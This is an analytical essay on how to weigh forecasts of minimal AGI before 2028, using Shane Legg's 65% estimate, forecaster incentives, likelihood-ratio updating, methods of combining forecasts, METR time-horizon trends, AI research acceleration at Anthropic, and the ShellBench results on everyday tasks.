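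AI's economic effects have so far been closer to what sceptics expected. Most forecasters on the Institute's panel foresaw no large effect on employment or output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Wolfe's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has called his company's technological predictions roughly right but its social and economic ones "pretty wrong". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted in April 2025 that within a year big firms would have AI employees with their own memories and company accounts. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) calls this "dead wrong". Because such employees would have to remember and hold a job, they are much closer to minimal AGI than a mathematics benchmark is.

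Forecasters can appear to overestimate or underestimate AI progress, depending on which questions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger collects the loudest public forecasts, and only one of the five with a result came true, a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Loud forecasts tend to be bold, so we'd expect few of them to come true. Todd relies heavily on benchmarks, where AI has done better than forecasters expected. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament in which forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

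Timing also biases Todd's comparison. He wrote in October 2026, and several of his questions run to the end of the year. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a tally in October can include forecasts that have already proved too low, but those that are too high can't be identified until the deadline. This makes no difference on FrontierMath, where the gap between 32% and 94% is so large, but it could change the overall count. Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

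Some survey questions are hard to interpret even when they have a clear answer. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question that required the Institute's panellists to predict what a later panel would conclude about AI progress. A panellist might expect fast progress but doubt that the later panel would recognise it. The Institute corrected its description of the question and maintained that its main findings were unaffected. Its AGI question also depends on what the panel later agrees.

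None of the benchmarks in these comparisons tests whether an AI can learn a job over several weeks, as a minimal AGI must. AI has improved faster than people expected on the abilities that were measured, which is some reason to expect faster progress on learning a job too, since the same companies are working on both with the same growing resources. But this evidence is weak because AI's abilities are so uneven.

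Legg's shorter-range forecasts add only a little evidence. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. It didn't arrive, which gives him a Brier score of 0.01, but almost any sensible forecast would have scored about the same. We can't score his 2009 guess that machine learning would match the brain's cortex within ten years, because he set no test for it, although by 2019 neural networks could recognise objects and translate between languages. He did much better with his forecast from around 2001 about training data, and few people have been right about AI twenty years ahead, but that forecast concerned only the ingredients of AGI.

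## Deciding how much weight an enthusiast or company leader deserves

Shane Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI, and he expected AGI in the 2020s long before that company existed. This background gives readers some reason to distrust his 65% forecast and some reason to trust it, because his job gives him both an interest in the forecast and information that outsiders lack.

### Money, recruits and political aims

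AI companies have to raise money years before they can expect profits, and they compete for a small number of researchers. Both tasks are easier if people think AGI is close. An investor who expects it in 2028 will pay more for a share of the company than one who expects it in 2060. This affects the forecasts we hear even if everyone is sincere, because people who doubt the plan are less likely to end up running the company. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that a chief executive's intelligence can't outweigh such incentives, so the public should treat chief executives' forecasts as "a weak data point".

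Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a broader case for distrust. Hype about a gadget usually ends when people can buy it, but "deep hype" lasts much longer because its promises concern a distant and loosely defined future, and investors can't tell whether the promises are failing. The argument fits a phrase such as "a few short years away", which a speaker can repeat for decades, better than it fits Legg's forecast, which included a deadline and a probability. The argument is also theoretical, drawn from what promoters of AGI have said and written. Testing whether fundraising affects leaders' forecasts would require comparing the forecasts they give while raising funds with those they give at other times.

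Some leaders also want to influence governments. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means the point when AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he later said that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AI seriously enough. Two months later he called for a US-led AI watchdog, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

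In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis said that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end the show with the "foothills" phrase, and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought. He was explaining his choice of words, and he didn't say he had made up the date. By "singularity" he meant the era we are already in, a milder meaning than usual. People can choose alarming words for something they sincerely believe. But a speaker with a political aim has a reason to stress the early end of a range and leave out the late end, so we should ask for both ends.

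Politics can also give leaders a reason to play down what they expect. Axios reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. A leader who tells Washington that his next model may match the human brain risks similar restrictions.

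### Why optimists gather in the field

A group's forecasts can be biased even if none of its members has anything to gain. Suppose ten equally well-informed students expect AGI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, an average of 55. If only the three most optimistic go into AGI research, the average in that field will be 20 years. The seven who stay out will average 70 years, so they are biased too, but by less.

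AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a selection bias like this helps explain why AGI researchers expect human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats that gap as a probable upper limit on the bias, since other causes could explain part of it. The argument applies only to forecasts that rely on personal judgement. An AGI researcher's optimism wouldn't matter if the forecast used an explicit method that other people could check for this bias.

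The gap might also exist because AGI researchers know more. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of them gave earlier dates than the median researcher in the rest of AI. She considered three explanations:

- AGI researchers underestimate how long their own project will take, as people commonly do. If so, their waiting times might all be some fraction, such as half, of other researchers' waiting times.
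- Optimists choose the field. Their forecasts would then look like the early part of the range among AI researchers in general.
- They are better informed. Their forecasts might then fall in a narrower band, or avoid dates that insiders know to be unrealistic.

Grace concluded that the data roughly fitted all three and couldn't separate them. AI Impacts reports that the gap ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty between the least optimistic. Halving every waiting time would produce such a pattern, because it takes 5 years off a wait of 10 and 60 off a wait of 120. Selection could also produce it, and Grace found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. These forecasts are more than a decade old, so two decades is a poor guide to the size of the bias today, especially for someone whose deadline is thirteen months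 away.

A survey of AI company staff has the same problem. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares it to asking specialists in the philosophy of religion whether God exists and presenting their answer as the view of philosophers in general. A wider survey, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, helps. It questioned researchers who had published at leading AI venues and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. The same commenter suspects some selection in an earlier AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of only about 17%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answered hold different views from those who didn't, and checks on known characteristics can't completely rule that out.

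Forecasts go through another selection before they reach the public. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* points out that people are more likely to repeat a shockingly early date than one in the 2100s, because it is more interesting. Suppose 5 of 100 researchers expect AGI within two years, and journalists quote 4 of those 5 but only 5 of the other 95. The early date will then appear in four of nine quotations, or 44%, although only 5% of the researchers expect AGI that soon. People who get their forecasts from friends may hear an equally unrepresentative sample.

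In 2009, Legg wrote in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and left AGI out of their papers for fear that other academics would think them cranks. He concluded that the people arguing about AGI online were "a very particular subset" of the field.

### What insiders can see

Company researchers can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it. For example, the OpenAI model that produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than the one customers could use. This head start helps most with forecasts of near dates and hardly matters for a forecast about 2050. If insiders see each model six months early, they have already seen almost half of the progress that outsiders must guess at when forecasting thirteen months ahead.

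Companies can also measure things that outsiders can only infer from indirect signs, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and think the companies are best placed to track it. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers checked and revised it.

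80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. They have also been too optimistic, though perhaps only by a few years. This suggests correcting their dates instead of ignoring them. Todd estimates that events typically took one to three times as long as leaders expected. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. Nobody knows whether a correction based on forecasts of a few months also works for forecasts of a few years, but the wider range is probably more realistic than the original.

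Forecasts based on inside information still depend heavily on judgement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. If internal measurements settled the question, they would agree. Most insiders also see only one company's unreleased models.

Spending is often better evidence of belief than speeches, and Sarma and colleagues treat investments as informed bets by people risking their own money. But a large investment doesn't show that the investor thinks success is likely. An investor who would get back twenty times their stake if a company succeeds should be willing to invest at a 10% chance of success, because the expected return is twice the stake. Investors can also profit by selling their shares to more optimistic people, even if AGI never arrives.

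A long public record can answer some doubts about motive. Legg was already forecasting that AGI would arrive in the 2020s when such a forecast could harm a researcher's reputation, and before he had a company to promote. So DeepMind's need for money can't explain how he came to the forecast, though it might help explain why he kept it. But he had plans for the field even before DeepMind. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* describes a blog post from that time in which he proposed a kind of venture capital company that would back several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. His early record also doesn't rule out selection, since he may have entered the field because he believed AGI was coming.

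### How much a statement should change a reader's estimate

We can put these considerations together with a likelihood ratio, which here compares how likely someone is to make a statement if AGI is near and if it isn't. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives minimal AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2028, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A company leader then says publicly that it will arrive by then.

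| Chance of the statement if AGI will arrive before 2028 | Chance of the statement if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 32.5% |

The leader in the second row would probably make the claim whether or not AGI is near, so the reader learns very little from hearing it again. The reader would learn more if the leader stopped making it. There is a 10% chance of that if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 and the reader's probability that AGI is near would fall from 30% to about 18%. A change of mind in either direction is therefore often better evidence than a repeated view.

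The reasons a leader gives for changing a forecast also matter. If a leader says that a new model learned an office job in three weeks, outsiders can ask how the company tested it and whether the model also worked in other jobs. With only a new date, they have to guess whether the change reflects a test, a conversation or a fundraising round.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 should not change the reader's estimate. A participant in the discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes the research writer Nathan Witkin as saying that a well-known graph of AI time horizons, from the research organisation METR, has such serious errors that "the proper update is zero". That is a very strong claim, because even a badly flawed measurement is usually a little more likely to show fast progress when progress is fast. A ratio of only 1.2 would raise the reader's estimate from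 30% to 34%.

### Applying the same tests to sceptics

Sceptics also have reputations and audiences. Gary Marcus ended his post contrasting two of Hassabis's forecasts by asking readers to subscribe, as many newsletter writers do. He is known as a critic of language models and favours hybrid systems that combine different methods. If language models led to AGI, both his reputation and his preferred approach would suffer. This doesn't make him wrong, but he has the same kind of interest as a company leader, though presumably with much less money involved.

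He also has relevant experience. According to R&D World, he built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and he has warned since 1998 that such systems often fail outside the situations they were trained on. His record of predictions is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users did complain about it at launch, but he also dismissed a prediction about mathematics as fantasy, and that prediction now looks right.

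| Question | Legg | Hassabis | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could he gain if people believe him? | success for his employer and attention for its AGI work | success for the same company, and the regulation he wants | readers, and support for the methods he favours |
| Can he see unreleased models? | yes, at Google DeepMind | yes, at Google DeepMind | he doesn't work for a frontier AI company |
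| How long has he held the view? | since about 1999, by his own account in 2009 | since 2010, by his own account | since 1998, by his own account |
| What has he committed himself to? | 65% before 2028 | two to three years, with no probability | no AGI this decade, with no probability |

The likelihood ratio applies to sceptics too. Suppose Marcus has a 95% chance of denying that AGI is near if it isn't, and a 90% chance of denying it even if it is. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near should then lower that only to about 29% after another denial. If Marcus stopped denying it, the ratio would be 10% to 5%, and the reader should go from 30% to about 46%.

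An expert who becomes sceptical deserves more attention than another essay from a lifelong sceptic. R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, publicly changed his mind about language models and praised Marcus for pointing out their limits. Sutton was famous for arguing that methods which use ever more computing power win in the end, so few people would have expected him to side with Marcus. But he did so by October 2025, before the large gains of 2026, so his reasons may not apply to newer models.

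Sceptics can also make commitments that others can check. In the discussion about AI sceptics, one participant offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, with $20 going to the winner's choice of charity. The bet has a date and a clear result, though the stake is too small to show much confidence. Winning it wouldn't show that AGI is far away, because AI could be very capable before firms pay that much for it.

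### What Legg's move to 65% reveals

Legg's new figure is more informative than another repetition of 50% would have been, because he had given the old one for so long. He evidently does not raise his estimate after every impressive product launch. He was still at 50% on 16 September 2026, when, as CNA reported, he launched the DeepMind Institute to broaden public discussion of AGI. That would have been a good day to announce a higher number if he had wanted publicity, but he waited another ten weeks.

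We can estimate how strong Legg must have found the new evidence. If both figures were for the start of 2028, the passage of time alone would have lowered his old forecast to between 45% and 49% by late November. Raising it to 65% would then have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to 2.3. If the old figure was for the end of 2028, the required ratio was about 4.8 to 7.9. The smaller ratios are easier to believe, because Legg had barely changed his forecast in fifteen years and would have needed an extraordinary reason for the larger ones.

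A reader who started at 30% could accept a ratio of about 2 and go up to 46%, but only if the reader had none of Legg's evidence already and trusted his reading of it. Legg named no measurements, so we don't know whether that is the case. The right response depends on what changed his mind:

- Private results at Google DeepMind could justify most of the increase, because outsiders haven't seen them.
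- Public results should have little further effect on someone who has already taken them into account. Otherwise the same result counts twice, once directly and again through Legg.
- A rethink of old evidence is worth as much as his reasoning, which nobody else can examine until he explains it.

One clue comes from his 2011 interview, in which he was asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one to another. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games resemble the first part of this. But they came out on 3 September, and he was still at 50% almost two weeks later, so they probably weren't the whole reason, unless he took time to absorb them.

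It would help a great deal if Legg briefly explained which of the weaknesses he listed in December 2025 had shrunk, and which tests showed it. Without that explanation, a reader whose own estimate is 30% might reasonably keep it there or raise it to as much as 46%, but has no good reason to adopt Legg's 65%. Moving from 30% to 65% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, roughly twice as strong as the evidence that moved Legg.

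### Combining forecasts of the same event

Readers who don't want to choose one forecaster can combine several. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group it reviews, from company leaders to superforecasters, because each has different faults. Epoch AI found that the median of many forecasts came close to the actual result on most of its benchmarks for 2025, which gives some support to this approach. But the forecasts have to be about the same event by the same date. Averaging Legg's 65% with someone's probability for an AI that can do every job would not estimate the probability of either event.

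Suppose three people give minimal AGI a 65%, 30% and 10% chance of arriving before 2028. The plain average is

(65% + 30% + 10%) / 3 = 35%

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The three odds are 1.857, 0.429 and 0.111, so the combined odds are

(1.857 × 0.429 × 0.111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.446

which is a probability of 0.446 / 1.446, or about 31%.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that if all three people see the same new evidence and each doubles their odds, the combined odds also double. With a plain average, the result depends on the order of the steps. Doubling each person's odds and then averaging the probabilities gives about 48%, while averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 52%.

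But the geometric mean gives extreme forecasts much more influence. If the lowest forecast were 1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall only to 32%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 17%. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other forecasts were. The geometric mean is sensible when each person has thought carefully about the difference between 10% and 1%, but the plain average or the median is safer when some of them may be exaggerating.

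The bigger danger is counting the same information several times. Suppose three insiders each make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2. If their reasons are independent, a reader who starts at 30% should go up to 77%. If all three rely on the same internal test, the reader should go up to 46%, the same as if only one of them had spoken.

Most cases fall between these extremes. If n forecasters are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

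n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of minimal AGI, but it is probably high, because the forecasters follow the same benchmarks and read one another's work.

Legg and Hassabis founded the same company and can see many of the same results, so their forecasts are not fully independent. Eli Lifland is a leader of the forecasting group Samotsvety and also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so a reader who cites both is partly citing him twice. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they call these methods independent. The methods differ, but the people using them all watched language models improve at the same time, so their agreement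 is some evidence, though less than three separate discoveries would provide.

One remedy is to group related forecasters before combining their forecasts. Suppose three colleagues at one company all say 65%, and two unconnected outsiders say 30% and 10%. The average of all five is 47%. Counting the colleagues as one source lowers it to 35%. The best figure lies between the two, and it is closer to 35% the more the colleagues rely on the same evidence.

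### Mistakes to avoid

- Dismissing a claim only because the speaker profits from it. A strong enough motive can bring the likelihood ratio down to 1, which leaves the reader's estimate where it was. It doesn't turn the claim into evidence that AGI is far away. People who sell umbrellas are sometimes right about rain.
- Discounting for the same bias twice. A reader who adds several years to an insider's date because insiders are too optimistic shouldn't also ignore the corrected date for that reason.
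- Judging enthusiasts by the ones who succeeded. The Wright brothers believed in flying machines and were right, but so did the members of a French society founded in 1863 to promote heavier-than-air flight, forty years before the Wrights flew. In 1863 nobody could have known which enthusiasts to follow.
- Accepting excuses in advance. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. He may be right, but anyone could use that prediction to wave away fair objections, so both sides should agree on a test beforehand.
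- Treating disagreement as a reason to do nothing. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a flight on which 30% of experts expect the aeroplane to explode and 70% don't. The passengers have no consensus to rely on, but they would be foolish to board.

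## Reading the evidence on how fast the gap is closing

The gap that matters for Legg's forecast is the set of ordinary tasks that AI still fails. This gap is hard to measure directly, so most people judge the pace from how long a software task AI can finish, how quickly its benchmark scores rise and how much it speeds up AI research. All of these measures moved fast in 2026. But they mostly cover abilities that were already strong, and they could keep improving for years while one persistent weakness kept AI short of minimal AGI.

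### Time horizons

METR's time horizon comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve for the model's chance of success:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, so a model may finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

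METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, but they have since doubled faster. Ryan Greenblatt already saw faster growth in August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised their estimates in April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The latest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

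| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days (6.9 months) | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | 135 days (4.4 months) | Greenblatt |
| April 2026 | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | Faisal |

The newest readings are also the least certain, because METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to find its horizon. Understanding AI explained that by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March, was "at least 16 hours", but METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then.

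On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working year of 2,000 hours gives a working month of about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes

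log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At one doubling every four months, the remaining doublings would take about 13.5 months from March 2026, until roughly May 2027. At one every seven months, they would take about 24 months, until March 2028. AI would get there before Legg's deadline only if the doubling time is shorter than about 6.3 months.

Astra offers a rough check on the two doubling rates. Doubling every four months would put the horizon at about 42 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and doubling every seven months would put it at about 28. Astra's horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, favours the faster rate, although METR had changed its tasks in between. From 40 hours in September, a working month is only about two doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in November 2027 even at the seven-month rate.

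These dates are for 50% success, which is too unreliable for an employer to accept in clerical work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as four hours at 80% success. Combined with its 16-hour horizon at 50%, this makes β equal to 1, so the curve implies horizons of about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%.

| Required success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
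|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | end of December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 95% | about 50 minutes | 7.6 | October 2028 | August 2030 |

The bottom row is the least certain, because METR fits its curve to the whole range of tasks, and that curve may not describe rare failures well. Even so, changing the required reliability moves the date by more than a year at either rate.

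The 167-hour threshold is also a guess. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required from three years to one because a single model impressed him. If minimal AGI needed a 50% horizon of one working year, models would reach it in July 2028 at the four-month rate.

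A larger problem in applying any of this to minimal AGI is that the tasks are mostly software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to reading the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers in general. A typical adult can't do a month of software engineering, so Legg's bar doesn't require it. In the first month of a job, though, a typical adult learns from colleagues and remembers the next day what they learned. A model that takes an afternoon to finish a programming task that would take a person a month can keep everything in its context window, so the task may not test its lasting memory.

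### The same measure on real research work

OpenAI has started to publish how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration*, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in seven months, but they still leave the agents far below METR's result of 50% success on tasks that would take a person a working week.

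Naam uses such figures to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Predictions based on benchmark scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

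OpenAI's progress looks fast or slow depending on the success rate we use. If we treat its two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit METR's type of curve to them, we get these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each date and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's staff may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But the calculation suggests how OpenAI and Naam can both be right. The agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but only slightly better at finishing short tasks almost every time, and minimal AGI depends heavily on the short tasks.

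Part of the gap between METR's horizons and Naam's comes from whose speed they use as the baseline. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher working on familiar code is a much harder comparison than the typical person in Legg's definition. This narrows the gap for our purposes, but it doesn't explain why reliability improved so slowly.

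### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts models that took different tests on the same scale. Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already do 46% of short research tasks on their own").

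Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points means it doubles every 3.7 months. Both are close to what METR found, but the agreement provides less support than it appears to, because the rule comes from models METR had already tested.

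Epoch AI has also examined whether progress sped up. Its researchers fitted several curves to four measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Progress accelerated on three of them: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The researchers link the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

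No point on the index corresponds to minimal AGI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that no AI measure has units of constant size. A one-degree rise is the same change in temperature whether it starts at 20 degrees or 30, but nobody has shown that ten index points mean the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. So "twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, and the remaining weaknesses may not shrink twice as fast. If few of the benchmarks test lasting memory, the score can rise while memory does not improve. The average of the ten psychometric scores has the same problem.

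### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, past trends will underestimate future progress. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's computing power, staffing, surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

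The main published number is the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) gives as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

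The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Lorica notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 also makes its later pace look better, and Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 1.17 times Epoch's 14. Legg's forecast is about the first minimal AGI from any developer, so the pace of the whole frontier matters more than one company's. A figure of 1.2 to 1.4 is probably a better guide to that pace than 2. However, the fastest progress may be in unreleased models, which outsiders can't include for every company.

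Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also lists reasons why its figure might be too low or too high. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated AI's growing effects in the real world.

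Staff estimates are much higher. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for another model a few months earlier. The measured pace of research only doubled, so research can't be going 12 times faster. METR (2026), in a survey of AI use from May, distinguishes speed from value. A researcher may produce ten charts in the time one used to take but need only two of them. In another review that month, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

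Kwa (2026) based an estimate on the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

For Legg's forecast, we can turn a faster pace into extra time. About 13 months separate his November post from the start of 2028.

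| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Progress before 2028, in months at the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 16 |
| 1.4 times | 18 |
| 2 times | 26 |
| 3 times | 40 |

These calculations apply only to the kind of task METR measured. Legg expects some of the remaining weaknesses to need new algorithms, and AI has contributed less to new ideas than to implementing them. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the core ideas behind its latest models. Some who work on the earlier stage had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. A method for continual learning could come from people or AI, but the doubled pace is weak evidence about when.

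### What the AI Futures Project concluded

The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the team's own scenario. The team's most aggressive model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November. The team now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up, will probably arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

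That is a much higher bar than minimal AGI. An AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks should be able to do nearly everything typical people can, so anyone who accepts the 35–65% should give minimal AGI before 2028 at least about as high a chance. Legg's 65% then looks moderate. However, an AI could outperform experts at "virtually" all tasks and still fail one ordinary task, which would disqualify it under Legg's test.

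Several methods give dates for the arrival of a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to work on) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. A fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These estimates aren't independent, because several rely on the same redacted report or on data from one company. If 1.4 is a better figure than 2, most of the dates move later together. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and the modelling may contain errors. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

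The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the same evidence seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had already said. If he is right about that, readers who already believed the companies should have changed their forecasts very little in November.

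### The abilities still missing

The newest direct evidence on consistency comes from ShellBench, a test of everyday computer chores. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents. The agent works among emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date and some of them phishing attempts, and does each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra came first and still completed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Its average success rate must therefore have been below

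0.5^(1/3) ≈ 79%

Some of the failures are the kind Legg's search team would look for. Across the models tested, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. Many adults have paid a bill twice, so someone should give the same tasks to people, but few parents forget to collect a child that often. That failure is stronger evidence against an early minimal AGI than any horizon or index score is for it. The software around the model also changed the scores considerably, so better software may fix some of the failures without a better model.

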